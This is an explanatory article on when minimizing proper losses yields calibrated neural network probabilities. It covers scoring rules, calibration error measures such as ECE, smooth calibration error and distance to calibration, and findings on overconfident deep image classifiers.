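# When minimizing a proper loss makes trained neural networks calibrated

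## Proper losses, calibration, and why one might be expected to give the other

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes usually gives a probability with its answer, such as 0.8 that a scan shows a tumour or 0.03 that a payment is fraudulent. The network is calibrated if these probabilities match how often the outcomes occur, so that about 80% of the scans to which it gives 0.8 show a tumour. Much of the theory comes from meteorology, where forecasters gave probabilities of rain long before neural networks were widely used.

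Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how bad each prediction was given what happened. The commonly used losses are proper, which means that predicting the true probability gives the lowest loss on average. One might therefore expect training to produce calibrated networks, and sometimes it does. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) recounts that the small networks of the early 2000s were well calibrated and the image classifiers of around 2017 were not, but many newer image classifiers and language models are.

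### Predictions and the losses that score them

The simplest case has two labels, 1 if an event happened and 0 if it did not. Let x be the model's input and y the label, with pairs (x, y) drawn from a fixed distribution. A predictor f assigns each input x a number f(x) between 0 and 1, the predicted probability that y = 1. The true conditional probability is f\*(x) = E[y | x], the average label among cases with exactly that input.

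We never observe f\*, and *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) begins its survey of the field with this difficulty. We can see whether it rained on a given day, but not that the chance of rain was 0.6. Training can only compare f(x) with the label, so the result depends on how the loss makes that comparison.

Let ℓ(y, v) be the loss for reporting probability v when the label turns out to be y. If the true probability is p, the expected loss of the report v is

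p · ℓ(1, v) + (1 − p) · ℓ(0, v).

The loss is proper if, for every p, the report v = p minimizes the expected loss. It is strictly proper if v = p is always the only minimizer.

Squared loss, (y − v)², passes the stricter test. Its expected value is

p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)v² = (v − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last part does not depend on the report at all, and the part before it is zero only at v = p.

Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened: −log v if y = 1, and −log(1 − v) if y = 0. The derivative of its expected value with respect to v is (v − p) / (v(1 − v)), which is negative when v < p and positive when v > p, so the minimum is again only at v = p. The two losses differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. Squared loss never exceeds 1, while log loss is unbounded. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.01 gives a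 log loss of about 4.6, and a forecast of 0.0001 gives about 9.2.

Not every reasonable-looking loss is proper. If an event has true probability 0.7, then under the absolute difference |y − v|, reporting 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.42, while reporting 1 has an expected loss of 0.30. A model trained with this loss would therefore learn to exaggerate. The zero-one score, which counts mistakes by checking only whether the label given the highest probability was correct, has a milder flaw. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, class it as proper but not strictly proper. Reports of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same score, so the score does not favor the correct one.

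Squared loss entered forecasting because of this kind of gaming. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that weather forecasters could do well under the existing scoring systems by "hedging" instead of forecasting what they believed, and proposed the squared score, now known as the Brier score, as a remedy. In one of the paper's examples, it rains on 3 occasions out of 10. A forecaster who can't tell the occasions apart does best by forecasting 0.3 every time, for an average squared loss of 0.21. Forecasting 0.2 every time gives 0.22. (Brier reports 0.42 instead of 0.21 because the 1950 formula adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately.)

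### Calibration is not accuracy

A predictor f is perfectly calibrated if E[y | f(x) = v] = v for every value v that it outputs. This means that among all the cases given probability v, the event happens in a fraction v of them. Because the definition averages over all cases with the same forecast, it barely constrains the forecast for any single case. Gopalan and Hu note that two predictors can both be calibrated even if one gives a day a 60% chance of rain and the other gives it 30%, since each groups that day with a different set of days.

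This makes calibration easy to achieve in a useless way. If it rains on 40% of days, a forecaster who announces 0.4 every morning is perfectly calibrated. Dawid remarked on this case in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), and DeGroot and Fienberg called such a forecaster well-calibrated but "clearly useless" in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (1983). On finite samples, the constant forecast can even look better calibrated than the true probabilities. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), always predicting the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, did at least as well as reporting the true probabilities on every calibration measure known until then.

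A predictor can also be accurate without being calibrated. Suppose the input fully determines whether an event will happen, and a predictor outputs 0.9 when it will and 0.1 when it won't. The predictor always favours the right label, and its squared loss is only 0.01. It is still miscalibrated, because the event happens every time it outputs 0.9, rather than 90% of the time.

Although the base rate is already calibrated, calibration is useful because it lets people act on a forecast as if it were the true probability. Gopalan and Hu give the example of someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by leaving it at home on a wet one. If this person knows the true probability of rain, the best rule is to carry the umbrella whenever that probability is at least 0.1. If the person has only a calibrated forecast, the same rule is still best, even when the forecast is far from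 f\*. If the forecast is miscalibrated, the best threshold could be anywhere.

### Splitting the squared loss in two

Expected squared loss contains a penalty for miscalibration, and a short calculation isolates it. Write f for f(x), and let c = E[y | f] be the frequency with which the event happens among cases that share a forecast. Then y − f = (y − c) + (c − f). Square both sides and take the average. Within a group of cases sharing a forecast, c − f is a constant and y − c averages to zero, so the cross term vanishes. What remains is

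E(y − f)² = E(f − E[y | f])² + E[Var(y | f)].

The first term on the right, the calibration term, is the average squared gap between the forecast and the frequency. It is zero exactly when f is calibrated. The second term, which statisticians call refinement, is the average variance of the label among cases with the same forecast. It is small when the forecasts sort the days into groups that are nearly all wet or nearly all dry.

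For example, suppose a forecaster says 0.8 on half the days and 0.2 on the other half, and it rains on 60% of the first group and 20% of the second. The forecast misses the frequency by 0.2 on the first group and matches it on the second, so the calibration term is ½ · 0.2² + ½ · 0² = 0.02. The variance of a 0-or-1 label with frequency c is c(1 − c), so the second term is ½ · 0.24 + ½ · 0.16 = 0.20. The total is 0.22.

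This forecaster could improve without learning any meteorology, by saying 0.6 in place of 0.8. The calibration term would drop to zero and the rest would stay as it was. Retreating to the base rate, which is 40% here, would also remove the calibration term, but at a price:

| Forecaster | Calibration term | Remaining term | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
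| Says 0.6 or 0.2 on the same days | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Says 0.4 every day | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The miscalibrated forecaster in the top row has a lower loss than the perfectly calibrated one in the bottom row, so a lower loss does not prove better calibration.

Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that the same split holds for every proper loss once a suitable measure of distance replaces the squared gap. They credit the original split, for squared loss, to work by Sanders in 1963 and Murphy in 1972. For log loss, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected extra log loss from reporting one probability when another is true. The forecaster who says 0.8 or 0.2 then has a calibration term of about 0.052 and a remaining term of about 0.587. Foster and Hart also show that the remaining term is the lowest loss anyone could reach by keeping the forecaster's groups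 of days and changing only the probability given for each.

Gopalan and Hu use a different split, which is easy to confuse with this one:

E(y − f)² = E(f − f\*)² + E(y − f\*)².

It measures how far f is from the truth, and the remainder is only the randomness that no predictor could remove. The variance of 0.24 on the days marked 0.8 may be entirely due to chance, or those days may be a mixture of days when rain was certain and days when sunshine was certain, which the forecaster cannot tell apart. The loss and the calibration term are the same in both cases, so neither can be used to distinguish them.

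### How a network produces a probability

The last layer of a network computes unrestricted numbers called logits, and a fixed formula turns them into probabilities. With two labels, there is one logit z, and the sigmoid turns it into a probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 2 gives about 0.88, and a logit of −2 gives about 0.12. Solving for z gives the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)).

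With more labels the network computes one logit for each, and the softmax function raises e to the power of every logit and divides by the sum:

probability of label k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_n)).

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Log loss is still minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label.

The largest of these probabilities, 0.67 in the example, is the network's confidence in its top answer. Much of the literature checks only a weaker requirement on this number, called confidence calibration. Among cases with confidence 0.67, for example, the top answer should be right 67% of the time. A network is overconfident if its confidence is higher than its accuracy.

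Softmax guarantees that the outputs are positive and add up to one, but not that they match how often each answer is correct. Doubling the logits in the example to 4, 2 and 0 leaves the top answer the same but raises its probability from 0.67 to 0.87. Both versions of the network make the same number of mistakes, so at most one can have the right confidence, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish them.

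### The common argument and its gap

For each input x, a strictly proper loss has its lowest expected value when f(x) = f\*(x), so f\* has the lowest expected loss of all possible predictors. And f\* is calibrated, because among inputs whose true probability is v, the event happens a fraction v of the time. So one might expect minimizing a proper loss to give a calibrated predictor.

Błasiok and colleagues call a looser version of this, in which training on any proper loss is enough, a folklore belief. They cite the user guide of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, on logistic regression, a model that passes a weighted sum of the input features through a sigmoid. An older edition of scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* stated that logistic regression "returns well calibrated predictions by default as it directly optimizes Log loss". The developers have since weakened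 this claim. Version 1.4 kept "by default" but gave the reason as the way the sigmoid and log loss fit together. The guide now states that logistic regression "is more likely to return well calibrated predictions by itself". It adds that the model in its demonstration does well on data that follow the form the model assumes, and with a well-chosen penalty on large weights.

The reason given since version 1.4 is correct, but it shows only that the average forecast equals the base rate, which the guide calls the balance property. The slope of the log loss with respect to the logit is f − y. Logistic regression normally includes a constant that shifts every logit by the same amount. At the minimum, with no penalty on the weights, changing this constant cannot lower the loss, so the average of f − y over the training data must be zero. A balanced model can still be badly overconfident, for example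 if it outputs 0.9 where the frequency is 0.7 and, equally often, 0.1 where the frequency is 0.3.

The argument is valid if we can search all possible predictors, know the whole distribution, and find the exact minimum. Real training meets none of these conditions. It searches a restricted family, such as networks of one design and size, which is unlikely to contain f\*. The best predictor in the family is then only the closest available approximation to f\*, and it may not be calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues give an example in which even logistic regression with the lowest log loss it can achieve is severely miscalibrated. Training also minimizes the average loss over a finite set of examples, which can differ greatly from the expected loss on new ones, and standard optimization methods find only an approximate minimum.

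Part of the argument still holds when the loss is only approximately minimized. Since E[y | f] is the average of f\* over cases that share a forecast, the calibration term is at most E(f − f\*)², the amount by which f's squared loss exceeds the lowest possible. If a network is within 0.01 of the best possible loss, its calibration term is at most 0.01, so the root-mean-square gap between forecast and frequency is at most 0.1. If the excess is 0.09, the bound on the gap rises to 0.3, which is too loose to be much use.

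Błasiok and colleagues point out that large networks are typically far from f\*, yet many are well calibrated. The common argument explains neither why these networks are calibrated nor why others are not. Calibration is a much weaker condition than reaching f\*, requiring only that no fixed relabelling of the outputs, such as replacing every 0.8 with 0.6, could lower the loss. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) traces this fact to work by Foster and Vohra in 1998.

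## Measuring how far a network's probabilities are from calibrated

Trained networks are almost never perfectly calibrated, so to compare them we need to measure how far each one is from calibrated. We also need to be able to estimate this measure from a test set of examples not used in training, which gives a finite list of predictions v₁, …, vₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ. Researchers have proposed many such measures, and their values can differ widely, ranging from 0 to 0.51 for one simple predictor described below.

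### Reliability diagrams and binned ECE

The most widely used measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It is the average gap between the prediction and the frequency with which the event happens among cases given that prediction:

ECE(f) = E |E[y | f] − f|.

This is the calibration term of the squared loss with an absolute value in place of the square. Estimating it directly would take many cases with exactly the same prediction, and a network rarely outputs the same number twice, so the usual method groups similar predictions into bins. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes the procedure, which divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width or with equal numbers of cases. The procedure computes the average prediction and the average label in each bin, then averages the absolute gaps between the two, weighting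 each bin by its share of the cases.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases and five bins of equal width:

| Predictions | Cases | Average prediction | Observed frequency | Gap | Gap × share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 400 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 150 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.006 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 150 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.015 |
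| 0.8 to 1 | 200 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.026 |

The last column adds up to a binned ECE of 0.055. A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average prediction, and a calibrated predictor's points lie on the diagonal. In this example the points lie above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, so the predictions are too extreme at both ends.

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, trace reliability diagrams to tables that meteorologists were compiling by 1920. They also point out that a reliability diagram is a regression estimate of the curve E[y | f], and that binning is one of the crudest ways to compute it.

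### What goes wrong with bins

The binned ECE depends on the choice of bins. If we put all 1,000 cases above into a single bin, the average prediction is 0.418 and the frequency is 0.391, so the same predictor's binned ECE falls from 0.055 to 0.027. It falls because predictions that were too low cancel predictions that were too high. On a fixed set of cases, merging bins never raises the binned ECE, so splitting them never lowers it.

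There is no agreed number of bins. *Calibrate* (2022), which describes a tool for inspecting model probabilities, gives 10 to 20 as the usual range. It also shows a classifier of breast cancer data whose diagram changes a great deal between 8 and 10 bins. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) cites two experimental studies in which the number of bins changed which of two models appeared better calibrated.

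Using many narrow bins limits the cancellation but makes the binned ECE overestimate the error more. With fewer cases in each bin, the observed frequency differs more from the true one by chance, and because the ECE uses absolute values, every such difference adds to the measured error. For a perfectly calibrated predictor whose predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the binned ECE with 10 bins averages about 0.1 on 100 test cases and about 0.01 on 10,000, although the true value is 0. With 100 bins, the average on 10,000 cases rises to about 0.03.

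We can remove part of this bias if we square the gaps instead of taking absolute values. Chance then adds about c(1 − c)/m to the expected squared gap of a bin with m cases and true frequency c, and we can estimate that amount from the same data and subtract it. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved that the number of samples needed by a corrected estimator, which meteorologists had introduced, grows with the square root of the number of bins, while the standard estimator needs a number proportional to the number of bins. Bins with equal numbers of cases also give less bias than bins of equal width, at least in simulations that imitate common networks and data sets.

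Correcting a binned estimate of expected calibration error (ECE) for noise does not recover the errors that cancelled inside a bin. Kumar and colleagues concluded that networks recalibrated by popular methods such as temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number, are less calibrated than reported, and that existing techniques could not measure how much less. A binned ECE can be too high because of noise or too low because of cancellation, and readers cannot tell which from the number alone.

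### A jump in ECE itself

Even with unlimited data, ECE without bins is flawed, because an arbitrarily small change in the predictor can move it from above 1/2 to 0. Suppose there are two equally likely inputs. One always has label 1 and gets the prediction 1/2 − ε, for a tiny ε > 0. The other always has label 0 and gets 1/2 + ε. Each prediction is 1/2 + ε away from the actual frequency of label 1, so the ECE is 1/2 + ε. If both predictions move by ε to exactly 1/2, half of the cases that get this prediction have label 1, so the ECE is 0.

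The jump carries over to binned ECE. With an even number of equal-width bins, a boundary at 1/2 separates the two predictions, and the binned ECE is 1/2 + ε. With an odd number, both predictions fall in the middle bin, and the binned ECE is 0.

Błasiok and colleagues, who work through the mirror image of this example, expect something similar in practice, since a network trained from a random start will probably give every input a slightly different probability. The ECE may then greatly overstate how far the network is from calibrated. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) identifies exactly where the jumps occur and proposes a continuous replacement.

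### Smooth calibration error

The jump arises because ECE treats 1/2 − ε and 1/2 + ε as unrelated predictions, however close they are. An equivalent definition of ECE shows how to avoid this. Suppose each error y − f(x) is multiplied by a weight w(f(x)) between −1 and 1 that depends only on the prediction. ECE is the largest average of these products over all choices of w. The average is largest when the weight is 1 wherever the event happens more often than predicted and −1 wherever it happens less often.

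The smooth calibration error, smCE, keeps this formula but allows only weights that change slowly:

smCE(f) = max over w of E[w(f(x)) · (y − f(x))],

where w ranges over all functions from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] with |w(s) − w(t)| ≤ |s − t|. Mathematicians call such functions 1-Lipschitz. Kakade and Foster introduced the measure in 2008 under the name weak calibration.

In the two-input example, the average is ½(½ + ε) · (w(½ − ε) − w(½ + ε)). The predictions are 2ε apart, so the two weights can differ by at most 2ε. The smCE is therefore ε/2 + ε², which is about ε/2 when ε is small and shrinks to 0 as the predictions approach 1/2. In general, changing a predictor by δ on average changes its smCE by at most 2δ.

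ECE and smCE are on different scales. A predictor that outputs 0.9 where the frequency is 0.7 and, equally often, 0.1 where it is 0.3 has an ECE of 0.2. Its smCE is 0.08, because the weights at 0.1 and 0.9 can differ by at most 0.8. So its smCE of 0.08 is not evidence that it is better calibrated than a predictor with an ECE of 0.1.

To compute smCE from a test set, we need the weights only at the n observed predictions. Call them z₁, …, zₙ. The task is then to

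maximize (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − vᵢ) zᵢ

subject to −1 ≤ zᵢ ≤ 1 and |zᵢ − zⱼ| ≤ |vᵢ − vⱼ| for all i and j.

This is a linear program, meaning its objective and constraints are linear, so standard software can solve it. Once the predictions are sorted, we only need to check neighbouring pairs. Connecting the solved weights with straight lines then gives a full function w.

Błasiok and colleagues prove that the smCE computed on n random test cases is, with high probability, within order 1/√n of the true smCE. Using four times as many cases therefore halves the error, and the method doesn't require choosing a bin width. The sample value still tends to be too high because the maximization partly fits noise, but this excess also shrinks like 1/√n, however many different predictions the network makes. Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, also bound the difference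 for training cases, but their guarantee is weaker because it includes an extra term that grows with the complexity of the model family.

### Distance to the nearest calibrated predictor

Being computable does not make a measure the right one. Błasiok and colleagues ask what all these measures should be approximating, and propose the distance to calibration:

dCE(f) = min over perfectly calibrated g of E|f(x) − g(x)|.

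Every calibrated g comes from sorting the inputs into groups and predicting each group's frequency. In the two-input example, we can either group the inputs together, which gives 1/2 for both, or separate them, which gives 1 and 0. The constant 1/2 is closer to the predictor, at distance ε, so the predictor is nearly calibrated by this standard.

Unfortunately, predictions and labels alone do not determine the distance. Suppose a forecaster says 0.4 on half the days and 0.6 on the other half, and it rains on 60% of the former and 40% of the latter. Consider two explanations:

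- All days with the same forecast are alike. The nearest calibrated predictor then says 0.5 every day, at distance 0.1.
- A fifth of the days marked 0.4 are certain to be wet, a fifth of those marked 0.6 are certain to be dry, and every other day is a coin flip. Swapping the forecasts on just the certain days makes the forecaster perfectly calibrated. This changes a fifth of all forecasts by 0.2, so the distance is at most 0.04.

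Any list of forecasts and outcomes is equally likely under both explanations. Błasiok and colleagues therefore define a lower and an upper distance, the smallest and largest values of dCE consistent with the joint distribution of predictions and labels. The upper distance is also the distance to the nearest calibrated predictor that post-processing can produce, where post-processing means applying a fixed function to each prediction. For the rain forecaster, the upper distance is 0.1.

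The main theorem is that smCE equals the lower distance within a factor of 2:

½ · (lower distance) ≤ smCE ≤ 2 · (lower distance).

The right-hand inequality is easier to prove. A calibrated predictor has a weighted average error of 0 whatever the weights. If f lies within δ of a calibrated predictor on average, switching from that predictor to f changes the weighted error by at most 2δ. To prove the left-hand inequality, Błasiok and colleagues write the lower distance as a linear program. Its dual, a second optimization with the same optimal value, amounts to a search for slowly varying weights.

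Gopalan and colleagues gave a simpler proof in 2026. They consider moving probability mass to turn the joint distribution of predictions and labels into a calibrated one, and define the work required as the mass moved times the distance it moves. The least possible work, known as the earth mover's distance, equals the lower distance.

The upper distance can be much larger, but not without limit:

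lower distance ≤ dCE ≤ upper distance ≤ 4 · √(lower distance).

The square root is unavoidable. If the rain forecaster instead says 0.49 and 0.51, and it rains with frequencies of 0.51 and 0.49 respectively, the two explanations can give distances of 0.01 and 0.0004.

Binned ECE can also be repaired by adding the average bin width. Błasiok and colleagues prove that this sum is at least the upper distance. In the table of 1,000 cases, the sum is 0.055 + 0.2 = 0.255, so, sampling error aside, some calibrated predictor lies within that distance. This bound is not very informative, but with twenty bins the bin width would add only 0.05.

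### What no test set can reveal

The rain example rules out a precise estimate of dCE from predictions and labels. However many pairs we collect, we cannot tell a distance of order ε from one of order ε². Up to constants, smCE is as good as any estimate from such data can be.

This argument does not apply to the upper distance, which the distribution of pairs does determine, and Błasiok and colleagues left open whether a better estimate was possible. Gopalan and colleagues showed that it is, but that the number of samples needed grows with the number k of different predictions the predictor makes. Distinguishing an upper distance of order ε from one of order ε² takes at least on the order of √k samples. For a network that gives every input a different prediction, k is as large as the number of possible inputs, so no realistic test set is large enough.

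Even with access to the inputs, dCE can be hard to compute or estimate. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) shows that computing dCE exactly is NP-hard in general, so a fast exact method is unlikely to exist, although dCE can be approximated efficiently when the distribution is known. When the distribution is unknown, estimating dCE to within ε takes at least on the order of √N/ε samples, where N is the number of possible inputs.

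### Kernel measures and SmoothECE

Solving a linear program can be slow on large test sets and does not produce a plot. Two other measures avoid at least one of these drawbacks.

Kernel calibration error compares test cases in pairs. Its square is

(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢ − vᵢ)(yⱼ − vⱼ) · K(vᵢ, vⱼ),

where the kernel K is a number that is larger the closer two predictions are. If errors at similar predictions tend to have the same sign, the sum is large. If they have random signs, they cancel. Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain proposed the measure in 2018 as MMCE, because it is differentiable and a network can train against it directly.

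The bounds on kernel calibration error depend on the kernel. Błasiok and colleagues prove that with the Laplace kernel, K(s, t) = e^(−|s − t|), the error is at least a third of smCE and at most a constant times the square root of the lower distance. With the Gaussian kernel, e^(−(s − t)²), the error can be exponentially small while smCE is not. The full sum has n² terms, but averaging 10n randomly chosen terms estimates the squared error to within about 1/√n.

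SmoothECE, from Błasiok and Nakkiran, stays closer to the reliability diagram. It averages the errors y − f(x) of nearby predictions with Gaussian weights of width σ, then adds up the absolute values of the result over the whole range:

SmoothECE at width σ = ∫ |E[K_σ(t, f) · (y − f)]| dt.

Here K_σ is a Gaussian curve of width σ that folds back at 0 and 1, so no weight falls outside that range. Widening the curve never raises the value, so the value equals σ at exactly one width, which a binary search finds. SmoothECE is the value at that width. Because the width shrinks along with the error, the Gaussian does not cause the trouble here that it causes in MMCE, where the width is fixed.

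The SmoothECE gives an upper bound on the distance to calibration. A randomized correction that moves predictions by at most twice the SmoothECE on average would make the predictor perfectly calibrated. The same smoothing gives a continuous reliability diagram, with a line whose thickness shows how many predictions lie at each point. In one of Błasiok and Nakkiran's examples, the 15-bin ECE is 0.161 and the SmoothECE is 0.138, with an uncertainty of 0.016 from resampling the data.

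Applied to the two-input example with ε = 0.01, the measures give:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| ECE | 0.51 |
| Binned ECE, 10 equal-width bins | 0.51 |
| Binned ECE, 15 equal-width bins | 0 |
| Distance to calibration | 0.01 |
| smCE | 0.005 |
| Kernel calibration error (Laplace) | 0.05 |
| SmoothECE | 0.06 |

The last two are larger than the distance because they can grow like its square root, so comparing one model's SmoothECE with another's smCE would be meaningless.

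### When the jump in ECE is deserved

The value 0.51 reflects a real problem for someone who acts only when the prediction is at least 1/2. With the two-input predictor, this person is wrong every time, even though the smCE is small, and would be right every time by doing the opposite.

Gopalan and colleagues use this example to show that a low smooth calibration error (smCE) does not protect people who act when a prediction crosses a threshold. A low expected calibration error (ECE) does protect them, because it limits how much anyone could gain by relabelling the predictions. A newer measure, calibration decision loss, measures that gain exactly. Neither ECE nor calibration decision loss can be estimated efficiently from predictions and labels.

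The proposed remedy is to add random noise to the predictions before acting on them. With noise of up to σ in either direction, relabelling the noisy predictions can lower a bounded proper loss by at most the order of σ + smCE/σ. This bound is smallest when σ is about the square root of smCE. In the example, that noise hides which side of 1/2 a prediction started on, so the person is wrong about half the time instead of always. The guarantee covers only relabellings of the noisy predictions, so someone in the example who still had the originals could treat each one as if it were on the other side of 1/2 and make no mistakes.

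### More than two classes

A classifier with many classes outputs a whole list of probabilities, and there are several ways to ask whether they are calibrated.

**Confidence calibration**, the weaker requirement introduced earlier, concerns only the probability given to the top answer. That answer is either right or wrong, so every measure above applies unchanged, and testing confidence calibration is no harder than testing a two-class predictor. However, the other probabilities can still be wrong. For example, a classifier that always gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has perfect confidence calibration even if their frequencies are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3.

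**Class-wise calibration** catches that error. It requires each class to occur in 30% of the cases where the network gives it probability 0.3, and likewise for every other value. Testing it means solving one two-class problem per class. With a thousand classes, most of these problems have very few positive cases, so their results are noisy. Class-wise calibration does not guarantee confidence calibration either, because a class may get probability 0.4 as the top answer in some cases and as the runner-up in others, and the errors in the two groups can cancel.

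**Full calibration**, which appliedAI's *classifier calibration* (2021) calls strong calibration, requires that among all cases given the same list of probabilities, the classes occur with exactly those frequencies. It implies both of the other notions, but it is very hard to test because there are so many possible lists. Even if every probability is rounded to the nearest tenth, there are 66 lists that sum to one for 3 classes, 92,378 for 10 classes and about 3 × 10²³ for 1,000. Smoothing can replace the bins here too, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a version with Dirichlet kernels, which are bell-shaped weights for lists of probabilities. But smoothing still needs test cases with similar lists, and with many classes there are hardly any. Błasiok and Nakkiran note that researchers have not agreed on the best multi-class measure.

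### Which measure for which purpose

Most papers report the binned ECE of the top answer, so comparing with published results usually requires it. The comparison is fair only if both results use the same bins and the same number of test cases. To estimate the binned ECE that chance alone would produce, one can draw artificial labels at random from the network's own probabilities, which makes the network perfectly calibrated for those labels, and compute the binned ECE again. If the value for the real labels is no higher, the test set provides no evidence of miscalibration.

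SmoothECE is a better default for new work on two-class problems or on confidence, since it needs no bins and its diagram shows where the errors lie. However, the 2025 review lists a different measure under the same name, and SmoothECE is also easy to confuse with smCE. The Laplace-kernel error is useful in training as a differentiable penalty. Binned ECE plus the bin width is the simplest choice for certifying that a predictor is close to calibrated. For theory, smCE is the natural measure, and Błasiok and colleagues use it to connect calibration to the post-processing gap, which is how much a simple correction could still reduce the loss.

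A constant forecast of the base rate gets a perfect score on all of these measures, so whichever one we choose should be reported with the loss or some other indicator of how informative the predictions are. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) notes that SmoothECE diagrams do not show how informative a predictor is, and reports that two recalibration methods were hard to compare from those diagrams alone. It recommends plotting calibration and informativeness together.

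## How deep image classifiers were found overconfident, and how later ones differed

### Small networks in 2005

Neural networks produced well-calibrated probabilities in an early comparison of learning methods. In *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) tested ten methods on eight binary classification problems, including medical data and letter recognition. They trained every model on 4,000 cases and drew reliability diagrams with ten bins from large test sets. The points for neural networks lay close to the diagonal. Fitting a correction to the networks' outputs helped slightly on one problem but made them a little worse overall. Boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, gave predictions that were too far from 0 and 1, while naive Bayes, which treats the input features as independent, gave predictions that were too close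 to 0 and 1.

However, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana trained networks of many sizes and, for each problem, plotted only the one with the best calibration before or after correction. The diagrams would therefore have left out any badly calibrated variants.

### Larger networks in 2017

Twelve years later, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that newer networks were usually overconfident. They tested networks on six image datasets and several document datasets. The image datasets included CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They measured confidence calibration by ECE with 15 bins.

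The clearest contrast was on CIFAR-100, between LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, and a 110-layer ResNet. A ResNet has shortcuts that carry signals past some of its layers, which makes very deep networks trainable. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy.

| Data | Network | ECE |
|---|---|---|
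| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 0.049 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.165 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet, 5 layers | 0.030 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.046 |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.055 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet, 161 layers | 0.063 |
| House numbers | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.004 |
| News articles | Averaging network, 3 layers | 0.080 |

On CIFAR-10 the same two designs differ far less, so the CIFAR-100 result should not be taken as typical. Most of the ECE values Guo and colleagues measured were between 0.04 and 0.10. The very low ECE for house numbers is less impressive because the network misread only 2% of them. A network that is overconfident at every confidence level cannot have an ECE above its error rate, since confidence cannot exceed 1.

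Guo and colleagues then varied one design choice at a time. On CIFAR-100 they made ResNets deeper while keeping 64 filters per layer, and made 14-layer ResNets wider by adding filters. Greater depth and width could reduce the number of mistakes, but both raised the ECE substantially. Even the smallest of these networks were somewhat miscalibrated.

Batch normalization, which rescales the values passing between layers to stabilize training, also worsened calibration when added to a six-layer convolutional network, though it improved accuracy slightly. This happened at both low and high learning rates. By contrast, increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved the calibration of a 110-layer ResNet, and kept improving it well past the point where accuracy was best. Designers had been using less weight decay, and the best ImageNet models of 2015 used about a tenth as much as their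 predecessors.

These experiments show that each choice can affect calibration in the networks tested, but not how much each contributes to the difference in calibration between LeNet and a modern ResNet, which differ in many ways at once. Guo and colleagues wrote that they could not claim causality.

### Rising log loss and falling error

In the same paper, Guo and colleagues tracked the error rate and log loss, which is a proper loss, of a 110-layer ResNet on test images as it trained on CIFAR-100. When they cut the learning rate to a tenth after 250 passes through the data, both dropped immediately. The log loss then began to rise again, while the error rate kept falling, from 29% to 27%.

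Log loss can rise while the error rate falls because each mistake adds the same amount to the error rate, however confident the network was. Suppose a network misclassifies an image and gives the correct class a probability of 0.05. If that probability falls to 0.001, the log loss on the image rises from 3.0 to 6.9, but the number of mistakes stays the same. A few such increases can outweigh the reduction in log loss from classifying more images correctly.

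Meanwhile, the log loss on the training images can keep falling, because a network that already classifies nearly all of them correctly can lower the loss further by becoming more confident. Guo and colleagues concluded that the network was becoming more accurate while its probabilities became less well calibrated. Most of the miscalibration was general overconfidence, since temperature scaling, which fits a single number, cut the ResNet's ECE from 0.165 to 0.013.

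### Images unlike the training data

These tests used images from the same source as the training data, but a classifier in use may be given blurred, badly lit or unfamiliar ones. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet on images distorted in 16 ways, each at five intensities. As the distortion increased, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so calibration worsened.

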